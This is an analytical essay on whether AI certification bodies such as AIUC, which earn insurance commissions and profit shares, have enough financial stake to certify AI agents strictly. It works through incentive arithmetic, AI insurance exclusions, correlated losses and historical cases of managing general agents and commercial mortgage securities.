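Lovable, whose AI agent writes software for people who mostly can't program, is a less clear case because its certificate may have come without an insurance policy. Lovable (2026) announced the certificate on 22 July without mentioning insurance. Three weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's* that customers who use a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's of London. Mindgard, however, describes the insurance as a separate product that a company may buy after certification, which fits Kvist's account of how ElevenLabs bought its policy.

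Even "through Lloyd's" doesn't identify who would pay, because Lloyd's is a market in which many separate groups of investors, called syndicates, put up capital and accept risks. A certificate holder would need to know which syndicates had signed the policy.

Investors had put $15 million into AIUC by July 2025, when Fortune reported its launch, and $40 million by September 2026. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money during an early research phase while it collects data on AI risks. With that funding, AIUC can survive a year without a profit share, and its investors presumably care more about how many companies adopt the standard than about one year's commission.

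### The auditors

PowerToFly, a careers site, claims that because of the Lloyd's backing "the auditor has real skin in the game too". That seems to confuse AIUC with the audit firms. AIUC receives the commission Mindgard describes. Schellman is a separate firm, and a claim on the policy would not reduce its fee.

More accountants may soon do this work. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body that governs SOC 2, partnered with AIUC. The partners describe their certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). There is no sign that accountants would share in insured losses under this certification.

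Sharing losses would also be hard to reconcile with how accountants think about independence. The AICPA's code of conduct bars a firm from taking a contingent fee, one that depends on a result, from a client whose financial statements it audits. The rule covers payments by clients, so it might not stop an insurer from basing an auditor's pay on claims on AI agents. But it is based on the idea that a financial stake in the result makes an auditor harder to trust, whereas Kvist assumes that an evaluator is harder to trust without one.

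AIUC defines independence differently again. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends that functionally independent people review high-risk AI deployments, meaning people who neither develop nor operate the system. AIUC meets this definition when it certifies ElevenLabs, regardless of what it earns from the insurance.

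An auditor with no financial stake in insured losses could still lose its accreditation for being lenient, since AIUC accredits the auditors and could drop one whose clients produced too many claims. But whether AIUC would act depends on how much those claims affect its own income.

### One more weak applicant

Suppose an MGA that also issues certificates is deciding whether to pass one more applicant, which will then buy insurance. As long as the MGA's policies as a whole remain profitable for the carrier, passing the applicant adds this much to the MGA's income:

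*F* + *cP* + *k*(*P* − *cP* − *e* − *L*).

Here *F* is the certification fee, *P* is the insurance premium, and *c* is the commission rate, so *cP* is the MGA's basic commission. *e* is the insurer's expenses on the policy, and *L* is the expected insured loss. The bracketed term is the policy's profit, or its loss if negative, and *k* is the MGA's share of profits.

All the figures below are assumed. The fee is $60,000, the premium is $100,000, the commission rate is 20%, the insurer's expenses are $10,000, and the MGA receives 25% of profits. The applicant is weak, with an expected insured loss of $150,000.

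The policy then loses $80,000. This cuts the MGA's profit share by $20,000, but the MGA has earned $80,000 from the fee and the commission, so it still gains $60,000. The carrier bears the remaining $60,000 of the loss.

Under these terms, the MGA gains by passing applicants until the expected loss reaches $390,000. The table compares that limit with where others would stop.

| Who decides | Expected insured loss at which passing stops paying |
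|---|---|
| The carrier, after commission and profit share | $70,000 |
| An MGA that earns no certification fee | $150,000 |
| A certifier that collects the fee and the premium and bears the whole loss | $150,000 |
| An MGA that also earns the certification fee | $390,000 |

Most of the MGA's tolerance comes from the certification fee. An ordinary MGA, which earns nothing for issuing a certificate, would tolerate no more than $150,000. AIUC's founders see insurance as a restraint on the certifier, and it does restrain the certifier more than having no stake would. But for the carrier, an MGA that also sells certificates is a worse judge of applicants than one that doesn't.

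A larger profit share would help. At 50%, the limit falls from $390,000 to $230,000. To match a certifier that bears the whole loss, the MGA would have to take all of the policy's profit and losses, which would effectively make it the insurer.

Charging the weak applicant a higher premium gives the MGA even more reason to certify it. If the MGA recognises the risk and correctly doubles the premium to $200,000, the carrier breaks even, but the MGA's commission rises to $40,000, so it now earns $100,000 from passing the applicant.

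AIUC can often choose between passing a system now and making the developer fix it first. Kvist said on The Cognitive Revolution that some attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of testing, and that the rate often falls by 90% after the developer adds safeguards. Another round of testing takes AIUC time, but the carrier gets most of the benefit. If a round costs AIUC $20,000 and reduces the carrier's expected claims by $60,000, a 25% profit share returns only $15,000 to AIUC, which loses $5,000 on the round.

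### When there is no profit share to lose

If the carrier is already losing money on the MGA's policies, there is no profit to share and the last term of the formula is zero. The MGA then earns the full $80,000 in fee and commission from one more applicant, whether that applicant's expected loss is $150,000 or $5 million. A stake in profits therefore gives the MGA the least reason to be strict when the carrier most needs it to be. If AIUC's research phase is also unprofitable for its carriers, AIUC will set its first certification bars during such years.

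If the client buys no insurance, or buys it elsewhere, AIUC earns the $60,000 fee, and no claim can reduce its income because the client has no policy through AIUC.

A single large claim can also wipe out the profit, but the MGA's share can't fall below zero. Suppose the other policies are on course to make a $400,000 profit, and the MGA expects $100,000 of it. The weak applicant's expected loss is still $150,000, but it now comes from a 3% chance of a $5 million claim. The applicant adds $17,500 to the MGA's profit share if there is no claim, but if there is one, the MGA loses its $100,000 and the carrier pays everything else. On average, passing the applicant is worth about $94,000 to the MGA, compared with $60,000 when the losses were small and regular. The MGA would still come out slightly ahead by passing the applicant even if the chance of the $5 million claim were 80%.

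Kvist hopes to take the business toward rare, large losses. He described starting with risks that might cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, then moving up to hundreds of millions and eventually tens of billions. Premiums and commissions would grow too, but one claim could still be many times larger than a year's profit share.

Claims may also come in clusters. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification. Customers who get certified this way will share much of the same software, so one flaw could produce claims on many policies at once. AIUC recognised this kind of risk when it asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage monitoring of how many institutions depend on a common model or agent platform. The first few claims in such a cluster might use up an MGA's profit share, and the rest would cost the MGA nothing.

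### Losing the carrier

The founders reply that carriers would drop an MGA that cost them too much. Losing the carriers' business can cost an MGA much more than losing its profit share. Suppose AIUC's future business with its carriers is worth $2 million. Passing the weak applicant earns it $60,000, so a rise of three percentage points in the chance of losing that business would cancel the gain. In the example with the rare $5 million claim, the rise would have to be nearly five points.

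I think this is the stronger half of the founders' argument. An investor who lost money on a AAA bond had to work out whether the agency had been lenient or unlucky. A carrier sees every claim, can compare the total with AIUC's forecast, and can end the relationship without proving anything. It can also choose another MGA. Lloyd's *Armilla AI* describes one rival, founded in 2020, that deals only in AI liability insurance.

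But the carrier has to tell bad judgment from bad luck, which is hard with a small number of policies. Kvist's research phase makes it harder, because if everyone expects losses at first, early claims don't look like a warning. The threat also doesn't apply to certified agents that AIUC's carriers don't insure, because the carriers will never see a claim when one of those agents fails.

The $2 million figure also depends on AIUC being unable to replace a carrier it loses. An MGA that loses one carrier can look for another, and a new class of insurance tends to attract carriers that want to learn about it. Those carriers have an incentive to check the MGA's record before signing, but an MGA in a young market has only a short record.

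### Sliding commissions and carried-forward losses

Carriers can make an MGA's pay respond more strongly to claims, for example with a sliding-scale commission, which falls as the loss ratio (the share of premiums that goes on claims) rises. If the MGA loses half a percentage point of commission for each point that the loss ratio rises, each extra dollar of claims costs it 50 cents, twice as much as with a 25% profit share.

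These contracts usually set a minimum commission rate. If the rate can fall by at most five percentage points, the MGA can lose no more than $250,000 on its $5 million of premiums. Further claims then cost it nothing, as when there is no profit left to share.

A carrier can also carry losses forward. If the policies lose $1 million this year, the MGA gets no profit share until later profits have made up the $1 million. This partly fixes the problem of the bad year, since an additional claim now delays the next profit share. It works less well after a very large loss, because an MGA that would have to wait ten years for its next profit share may prefer to start again with another carrier and leave the deficit behind.

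For AIUC, the terms of a profit share matter more than whether one exists. A buyer who hears only that the certifier loses money when claims are paid can't tell whether it would lose five cents or fifty on the next dollar of claims, or whether it has already lost the most it can.

### Carriers that noticed too late

In their reply, the founders assume that carriers watch their MGAs closely. American insurers have sometimes failed to do so. Transit Casualty gave a string of MGAs authority to write policies. The MGAs earned commissions on the premiums they brought in, while Transit was liable for the claims. Transit collapsed in 1985, and *Failed Promises*, a 1990 report by a congressional subcommittee under John Dingell, treated it as a leading example of how insurers fail.

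Something similar happened in the late 1990s with Unicover Managers, which wrote reinsurance (insurance for insurers) covering workplace injuries on behalf of a pool of life insurers. Unicover took on far more underpriced business than the pool's members had expected, and the companies spent years disputing who should bear the losses. Reliance, one of the insurers involved, went into liquidation in 2001, though it also had other serious problems.

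The carrier may not keep the risk either. The Legion insurance companies issued many policies for programmes that other firms ran, and passed most of the risk to reinsurers. When reinsurers were slow to pay, Legion couldn't meet its obligations. Pennsylvania's regulator took control of it in 2002, and a court ordered its liquidation the following year.

A carrier that passes on most of its risk has less reason to check the MGA's work, since it earns a fee on every policy and expects others to pay most of the claims. Dattani said the risk often ends up with reinsurers. If AIUC's carriers pass on most of their risk, the firm with the strongest reason to drop a lenient certifier may be a reinsurer that has never dealt with AIUC.

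These failures show that a carrier can leave an MGA in charge until the carrier goes bankrupt, even though it sees the claims and is free to end the contract. They don't show that MGAs usually ruin their carriers. Many have worked with the same carriers for years without trouble, and congressional reports don't cover those cases. The failures also don't show how a profit share works on its own, because the MGAs made much of their money from volume.

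### The regulators' rules

In response, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of American state insurance regulators, drafted the Managing General Agents Act as a model law for states to adopt. The act requires a written contract that sets out what the MGA may insure, at what rates and up to what limits. The insurer must review the MGA's underwriting and claims handling on site at least twice a year. If the MGA sets aside money for future claims, the insurer must also get an actuary's opinion each year on whether those reserves are adequate.

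An MGA that controls claims payments or reserves can make early results look better than they are. The act also requires the insurer to hold back such an MGA's share of interim profits for one year on property insurance and five years on casualty insurance, which includes liability cover. Someone must verify the profits before the MGA gets paid.

Delaying the MGA's share of profits improves its incentive to be accurate, because it can't collect profits that later claims will erase. But when AIUC decides whether to certify, a dollar it might lose in five years matters less than the fee it will collect this month, especially if it isn't sure it will still be in business.

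The act might not cover AIUC anyway. It counts a firm as an MGA only if the firm writes premiums equal to at least 5% of the insurer's surplus (its assets minus its liabilities) in a quarter or a year. The firm must also either handle claims above $10,000 or negotiate reinsurance for the insurer. For a carrier with a $1 billion surplus, the first test means $50 million in premiums. A startup selling a new kind of insurance could easily fall below that, and its contract would then contain only the protections the carrier asked for.

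The rules also exist to keep the insurer solvent. Reviewers on site may find that AIUC charged too little to insure a weak agent, but if it charged enough, they have no reason to ask whether the agent should have been certified.

### Paying raters in the debt they rate

After the financial crisis, Yair Listokin and Benjamin Taibleson suggested a more direct way to give an evaluator a stake. In *If You Misrate, Then You Lose* (2010), they proposed paying rating agencies with the debt they rate instead of cash. An agency that overrated a bond would hold some of that bond and lose money when its price fell.

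This has a clear advantage over a profit share because bond prices react to bad news long before a default. If investors realized a rating was inflated, the agency could lose money within weeks of issuing it. An insurance policy has no market price, so AIUC would usually lose money only after a claim.

But the agency's stake is only as large as its fee, which at S&P's top 2008 rate for most corporate deals was $425,000 on a $1 billion issue. Suppose the agency takes that fee in the bonds it rates and inflates their rating. If the bonds then lose 40% of their value, the agency loses $170,000 but keeps $255,000. If an honest rating would have sent the issuer to a competitor, the agency would have earned nothing, so it does better by inflating. The proposal works best when the issuer will hire the agency whatever rating it gives, because an honest rating then earns the full fee and an inflated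 one earns less.

The agency would also have to keep the bonds, because it would have little at stake if it could sell them the next day or bet against them elsewhere. The proposal conflicts with American rules that bar a registered rating agency from rating a company whose securities it directly owns. The SEC, like the accountants, treats such a holding as a conflict of interest, since an owner gains when a good rating pushes up the price. Listokin and Taibleson's scheme has the same weakness if investors trust the rating and the agency can sell before they learn that it was too high.

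AI certification has no obvious equivalent of a rated bond yet, but Kvist expects one. He told TBPN that as AI risks outgrow what private insurers can absorb, investors will trade catastrophe bonds, whose holders lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. An evaluator could take part of its fee in bonds that cover the systems it certified, and agree to hold them until they mature. Unlike with a profit share, it would then lose money after a disaster even if its insurance business had already had a bad year. The loss would still be limited to the value of the bonds, so the evaluator would need to hold well over one year's fee in them before a $5 million claim worried it much more than a $500,000 one.

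## What insured losses leave out of users' losses

The second condition for loss-linked revenue is that insured losses track the harm to end users. An evaluator would lose no money over a harm that never became a claim, even if it paid every claim on the systems it certified. Several things have to happen before an insurer pays for a harm.

### From harm to claim

Suppose a travel company's AI agent gives a customer the wrong visa rules, and the airline won't let the customer board. To be compensated, the customer has to realise that the agent was at fault and prove it, which may be hard without a copy of the conversation. The customer also has to be entitled to compensation by law or contract and ask for it, and many people won't bother over a few hundred dollars. If the travel company then claims on its insurance, the policy has to cover that kind of loss, and the insurer pays only the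 part above the deductible, up to the policy's limit.

The passenger in the Air Canada case took the airline to a tribunal and won. But the chatbot's mistake cost the airline only 812 Canadian dollars, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think tank report. A policy with a $1,000 deductible would have paid nothing towards that. So one of the best-known AI failures, which AIUC's founders use as an example, might never have appeared in insured losses.

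Contracts block many larger claims. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other model providers offer comparable terms. If an agent company does the same, a customer that pays it $20,000 a year and loses $1 million can recover at most $20,000, so the company's liability insurer won't pay the customer more than that. The large model providers make an exception for intellectual property claims, but not for injuries, discrimination or fraud.

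A customer may have a good claim that no insurer accepts. The customer's business may blame the agent's developer, and the developer may reply that the customer gave the agent too much access. The law firm Fenwick adds in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that cover often depends on how the victim's lawyers describe the harm. If a hiring tool discriminates, for example, the claim probably belongs under an employment policy, not the policy for software errors. Insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a loss can end up covered by none of them.

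### What the evaluator ignores

Suppose a certified agent does $500,000 of expected harm a year. The policy excludes types of harm that account for $200,000 of this, and victims never claim for half of the remaining $300,000, so the insurer expects to pay $150,000. An evaluator that bore this entire payout would still ignore the other $350,000 of harm. With the 25% profit share assumed in the income formula, it would bear at most $37,500, or 7.5% of the harm. All these figures are assumed, including the share of harm that victims claim for.

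Giving the evaluator a larger stake wouldn't solve this. If it had to pay $3.33 for each dollar of insured losses, its expected bill would equal the full $500,000, but all of that would come from harms the policy covers. The evaluator would be too strict about those harms and would still save nothing by requiring a $30,000 safeguard that prevented $100,000 of excluded harm.

The carrier can also reduce claims without reducing harm to users. To cut the expected $150,000 in claims by a third, it could insist on a higher certification bar, which would prevent some of the harm. But it could save as much by excluding whatever causes a third of the claims, or by contesting claims until enough people give up. Users would then still suffer $500,000 of harm a year, while the evaluator's profit share would rise as if its testing had improved. AIUC helps design the policies sold with its certificates,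 so it may influence their wording as well as the certification bar.

Few customers will pay for a policy that covers almost nothing, which limits how far an insurer can narrow its cover, but only if customers notice the change. Fenwick warns that insurers can remove AI cover by revising definitions and standard forms, without adding an obvious exclusion, and that customers may find out only when they make a claim.

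A deductible is a useful gap in coverage because it leaves the developer with part of every loss, which gives it a reason to prevent accidents. But the developer's share of the loss doesn't affect the evaluator's income.

### Exclusions and new AI policies

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI and so often covered AI losses by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered them three generative AI exclusions for 2026. One of them, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes bodily injury and property damage from product liability cover if they arise out of generative AI. It defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", which describes nearly every AI agent on the market. The broadest exclusion applies to general liability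 policies and also removes "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.

In April 2026, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damages. CSIS, which cites that report, counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among the insurers seeking exclusions.

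Some insurers with approval to exclude AI may never do so. AIG says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that insurers often file broader language than they intend to use at first, but can then withdraw cover at a later renewal with little warning. In July, nobody interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) knew how many insurers had adopted the ISO wording, and no leading court case had settled its meaning. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording, defended exclusions by arguing that without them an underwriter might refuse a customer altogether.

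Some exclusions are much broader than ISO's. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might remove cover. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed a similar specimen exclusion to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association. The specimen excludes, among other things, promises made by "a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", which is almost exactly what went wrong at Air Canada.

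A table that CSIS takes from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, lists 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of corporate insurance policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the gap, because a company usually holds several policies and needs only one of them to pay. An employment policy, for example, isn't meant to cover a patent dispute. But the table also includes some risks that none of the eight policies covers.

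Other insurers have started to cover AI risks explicitly. HSB, part of Munich Re, designed a policy for small businesses that covers the three kinds of injury the ISO wording removes. It pays for legal defence, settlements and judgments when outsiders sue over a business's use of AI, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026 and similar wording to its intellectual property policy in September, according to Recamara (2026), *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*. Armilla AI, the managing general agent that competes with AIUC, offers limits of up to $25 million and includes a certification of the AI system with each policy.

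The exclusions could strengthen the link between claims and an evaluator's income. A July 2026 report by AIUC and co-authors, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may fall under conventional policies (summarised in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). If a certified agent leaks data and the customer's ordinary cyber insurer pays, AIUC's carrier may lose nothing, so AIUC's commission doesn't fall. Exclusions would move some of these losses into policies sold with a certificate, but they would also leave some victims with no insurer to pay them, because not every business will buy the replacement policy. AIUC stands to benefit from the finding, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry call the warnings overblown and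 part of a sales campaign.

### The harms in AIUC-1

In FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents* (2026), Kvist said the AIUC-1 standard addresses the risks that stop businesses from deploying agents at scale, and listed hallucinations, unauthorised actions, data leakage and security flaws. The ElevenLabs policy, which covers invented answers, leaked data and unauthorised advice, fits that purpose.

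The standard itself covers more. Its safety domain includes content that encourages self-harm, discriminatory or deceptive output, and high-risk advice, according to *AIUC-1 Safety Controls*, a summary by the software vendor Aguardic. The society domain covers the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Bad advice is the only one of these harms that clearly overlaps with the reported cover. A policy like HSB's might pay if a chatbot's advice led someone to injure themselves, since it covers bodily injury. It would be less help to someone who lost a job offer because an agent discriminated, since that person has suffered no bodily injury or property damage. A cyberattack might lead to a claim, but probably on the victim's own cyber policy.

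Developers still have to meet the standard's requirements on these harms, whether or not any insurer covers them. But a document is enough to satisfy some of the controls in these two domains, so the evaluator can choose how hard to test those controls in the areas where it has least to lose from a claim.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Weil expects insurers to add the pressure that strangers can't exert as customers, since liability policies cover harm to strangers too. But a stranger finds it harder than a customer to show what caused the harm. A hospital hit by ransomware will rarely be able to show that a particular AI agent wrote the code, and even then it would have to persuade a court that the agent's developer, as well as the criminal, should pay.

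The lawsuits that get filed give a skewed picture of the harm. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found that AI-related suits rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy and the misuse of personal data 10.2%. Companies that own patents and copyrights tend to have lawyers and clear legal rights. An evaluator that set its priorities by counting lawsuits would learn a lot about copyright but very little about ransomware.

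Some safety harms do reach court. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI. But an evaluator that waits for claims learns about such harms late, and it learns nothing from near misses. AIUC seems to recognise this last problem. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, it asked for a common way to classify near misses as well as incidents, including the control that prevented the loss.

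### One flaw, many policyholders

Insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. Suppose 1,000 businesses use certified agents, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about ten losses, or $10 million, and will almost never see more than 20. Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it causes all 1,000 losses at once. The expected harm is still $10 million a year, but it comes from a rare $1 billion event.

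If the insurer caps its total payments at $100 million, it covers essentially all the harm when failures are independent. When they are correlated, it expects to pay only $1 million of the $10 million in expected harm. An evaluator that paid all the insured losses would then have a tenth as much financial reason to look for the shared flaw, even though the average business faces the same danger. It would also see no claims in 99 years out of 100, and conclude that its testing was working.

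Caps like this protect insurers from bankruptcy by leaving more of the loss with policyholders and the people they harm. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The Royal Gazette reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, advises reinsurers to treat AI as a danger to the whole market and to limit their total exposure.

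Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that current tests don't give insurers what they need to price such losses. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) describes five gaps in the way the industry evaluates models:

- Benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's abilities, measure performance. A model with a high score can still invent facts or misread instructions in ways that create legal liability.
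- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Narrow tests encourage developers to build models that behave alike, so more of an insurer's customers may share the same weaknesses.
- The tests don't measure whether failures would hit many policyholders at once.
- Users can give a deployed system an effectively unlimited range of inputs, and fixed guardrails can't cover them all.

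Top scores on some benchmarks were also so close to the maximum that insurers could learn little from them about which customer was riskier. Gallagher Re was worried, too, about models that developers release only to selected partners, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Ed Pocock, its global head of cyber security, said that a model nobody can independently evaluate "cannot be meaningfully priced" (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Insurers would then charge more to account for their uncertainty, or cover less. If they cover less, an evaluator has a smaller stake in the harm when the risk is hardest to judge.

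AIUC avoids some of these problems by attacking the actual agent every quarter. Gallagher Re wants this kind of testing, with realistic inputs, deliberate attacks and repeated checks as models change. But each certificate covers one developer's agent, so an insurer can't tell from a thousand separate passes how many of the agents would fail together. If developers all add the same safeguards to pass the same tests, a way around those safeguards could work against many agents at once.

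### Losses beyond any insurer's capital

Insurance covers almost none of the largest losses. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. With a policy limit of $300 million, reportedly the most that OpenAI has been able to buy for emerging AI risks, the expected loss falls to $30,000 a year. An evaluator that shared in the insurer's losses would therefore lose very little income by ignoring the catastrophe.

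Weil thinks verifiers need to bear risk and wants to make liability insurance compulsory for frontier developers, but concedes this point. Extreme risks, Weil writes, are "unlikely to affect the premium", because the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. This limits the argument for insurance to harms that are reasonably likely and small enough to pay for.

AIUC accepts a similar constraint. Its July report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argues that policies that explicitly cover AI could have coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For catastrophes such as a biological attack or a loss of control over an AI system, it suggests other arrangements, including a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

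A backstop could compensate victims who would otherwise get nothing, but taxpayers would bear the extra loss, and the evaluator would have no added reason to prevent it. Weil proposes two measures that would put more pressure on developers. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened, and every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage when one of them causes a disaster. Near-miss damages are more promising for certification because developers would pay them before a catastrophe happens, but they would affect an evaluator only if its contract made it share the cost.

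### When the same precautions help

Weil replies that insurance can reduce risks it doesn't cover, because many precautions reduce both covered and uncovered risks. Better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents would prevent ordinary claims and also make catastrophes less likely. Weil's example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weakened safeguards and failed containment contributed to the breach, and a far worse accident could involve the same failures.

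The reply is persuasive for precautions that limit what an agent can do, regardless of who might be harmed. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC gives the example of an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund. The suggested controls include a list of approved tools, limits on transaction size, and a record of each action. An insurer might ask for these to avoid paying for bad refunds, but they would also make it harder for the agent to do something much worse with the same access.

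The overlap is weaker for precautions against a single harm. A filter that blocks instructions for making a biological weapon will prevent almost no ordinary claims, so an insurer has little financial reason to check whether it works. The same is true of tests for discriminatory language if the policy excludes discrimination claims. Some measures reduce claims without reducing harm. For instance, a disclaimer may stop a customer from recovering money after bad advice, even if the customer never read it.

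Insurers may also encourage too little of a precaution that reduces both insured losses and other harm. Take the agent that causes $500,000 of harm a year. Suppose basic monitoring costs the developer $20,000 and prevents $50,000 of insured losses and $60,000 of other harm. The insurer can offer a discount large enough to pay for it. Closer monitoring costs another $40,000 and prevents a further $15,000 of insured losses and $200,000 of other harm. It is well worth having, but the insurer can't afford a discount that covers its cost. The developer therefore buys only basic monitoring, and an evaluator that bears only insured losses has no financial reason to demand more.

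A precaution against ordinary losses can increase extreme ones. If one model fails less often than its rivals, an insurer may give a discount to every agent built on it. Each policyholder then has fewer small accidents, but more policyholders depend on the same model. Pocock warns of a similar effect when insurers can't evaluate models properly and treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. An evaluator whose income depended on this year's claims would have good reason to welcome the switch to the more reliable model, because claims would fall.

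## How evaluators that bore losses have behaved

No AI certifier has shared in insured losses for long enough to show how doing so affects its standards. But investors and insurers in other markets have judged risks for decades and paid when they were wrong, often with far more at stake than a commission. Four groups are useful comparisons: buyers of the riskiest part of commercial mortgage securities, mortgage insurers, bond insurers and cyber insurers. Each could refuse a risk, and others often took their acceptance as a sign that the risk was sound, though they didn't issue certificates as AIUC does.

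### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer. In 2012, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers perform many of the functions of regulators and courts. An insurer has to estimate how much harm an activity will cause, judge which precautions are worthwhile, and determine who was responsible after an accident. It can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover them.

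Critics of regulation by insurance, such as Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), point to insurers that underpriced risks to gain market share, failed to coordinate with each other, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. They accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but dispute how often and when it does.

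Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects examples from both sides and tries to find the conditions that separate them. Trout lists AIUC as an affiliation and discloses that the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research and that AIUC did not fund it. Dattani, Logue and Schwarcz commented on the article.

The framework has two steps. The first is to determine whether firms already take too little care, perhaps because they couldn't pay for a large accident, expect a government bailout, are racing competitors, or are overconfident. If they already take the right amount of care, insurance can only make things worse, since an insured firm has less to lose from an accident (economists call this moral hazard). The second step is to determine whether insurers will do enough to offset moral hazard by making firms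 more careful. That depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market.

In an invented example, a developer should spend $1 million a year on safety but spends $600,000. Insurance alone would make it less careful and reduce that to $500,000. If the insurer's inspections and discounts raise spending to $800,000, the developer spends more than it did without insurance, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If they raise it only to $550,000, the developer is less careful than it was without insurance, even though the insurer can truthfully say that its inspections work.

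Trout expects the least benefit for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own users, because customers and courts already put some pressure on the seller. The potential is greatest for catastrophes that harm outsiders. But insurers have distorted incentives of their own, and in mortgage finance those incentives did more of the damage than careless customers.

### First-loss buyers of commercial mortgages

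When a bank packages loans on offices and shops into securities, investors called B-piece buyers take the slice that bears the first losses. Levitin and Wachter (2013), in *The Commercial Real Estate Bubble*, describe how these buyers policed the market until about 2004. The bank showed them the loans before it completed the deal. The winning bidder then examined the loans more closely and could insist on removing any it didn't like.

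These buyers had good reason to look closely. The median deal contained only 53 loans, so a single failure mattered. For example, if a $10 million loan loses half its value in a $500 million deal with a $25 million first-loss slice, the deal loses 1%, but the first-loss buyer loses 20% of its investment.

The buyers could also act on what they found, because there were only a few of them and the bank's deal didn't work financially unless one of them bought the bottom slice. A bank that had to remove a loan had to keep it, often financed with borrowed money, so banks learned to leave out doubtful loans. Investors in the safer slices benefited from this scrutiny without doing it themselves.

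In 2004, CDOs began to outbid the traditional B-piece buyers. Many of the new buyers wanted only to repackage the first-loss slices and sell them on. ARCap, a real estate investment trust, warned other investors in October 2004 that these buyers cared about a loan's stability only until they could resell it. Lending standards fell. The share of loans on which the borrower initially paid only interest rose from 47% in 2004 to 86% in 2007, and some lenders counted rents from unsigned leases.

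Levitin and Wachter mostly blame the newcomers' lack of expertise, and say poor incentives made the problem worse. If they are right, this history is weaker evidence about the effect of bearing losses than it first seems, because the people judging the loans changed along with their stake in the losses.

Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, come closer to isolating the effect of having a stake. They studied well-informed investors who used CDOs to reduce their first-loss holdings without other investors being able to see it. The less of the first-loss slice these investors kept, the more likely the safer slices were to default. Sales to CDOs, often affiliated ones, within 12 months of the original deal accounted for the entire effect.

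The result held when Ashcraft and colleagues used differences in how easily first-loss investors could get CDO funding. An investor with good access could sell more for reasons unrelated to a particular deal's loans. This test matters because investors may have sold the slices they knew to be bad, which would make selling a symptom of weak loans and not a cause. The finding is probably the best piece of evidence for the founders' claim, since it suggests that informed people judged risks better when they had to bear the losses themselves.

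Outsiders also could not check whether the first-loss buyer had kept its stake. Investors in safer positions were relying on that buyer, which might have sold its position within the year without their knowing. An AI carrier that passes its risk on to reinsurers raises the same problem.

### A fee that was supposed to align interests

CDO managers also had a stake, much like a profit commission. Levitin and Wachter explain that a manager earned one fee before any investor was paid and another, typically twice as large, only after almost all the investors had been paid. If the assets did badly, the manager would lose the larger fee.

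This didn't make managers careful. Both fees grew with the size of the fund, and risky loans pay well until they default. The manager of a $500 million fund with fees of 0.1% and 0.2% a year (again, invented figures) earns $1.5 million a year while things go well. If the defaults arrive after five years, it keeps the $7.5 million it has already collected and still gets $500,000 a year as long as the fund can pay. If it had insisted on safer loans that returned too little to attract investors, there would have been no fund and no fee.

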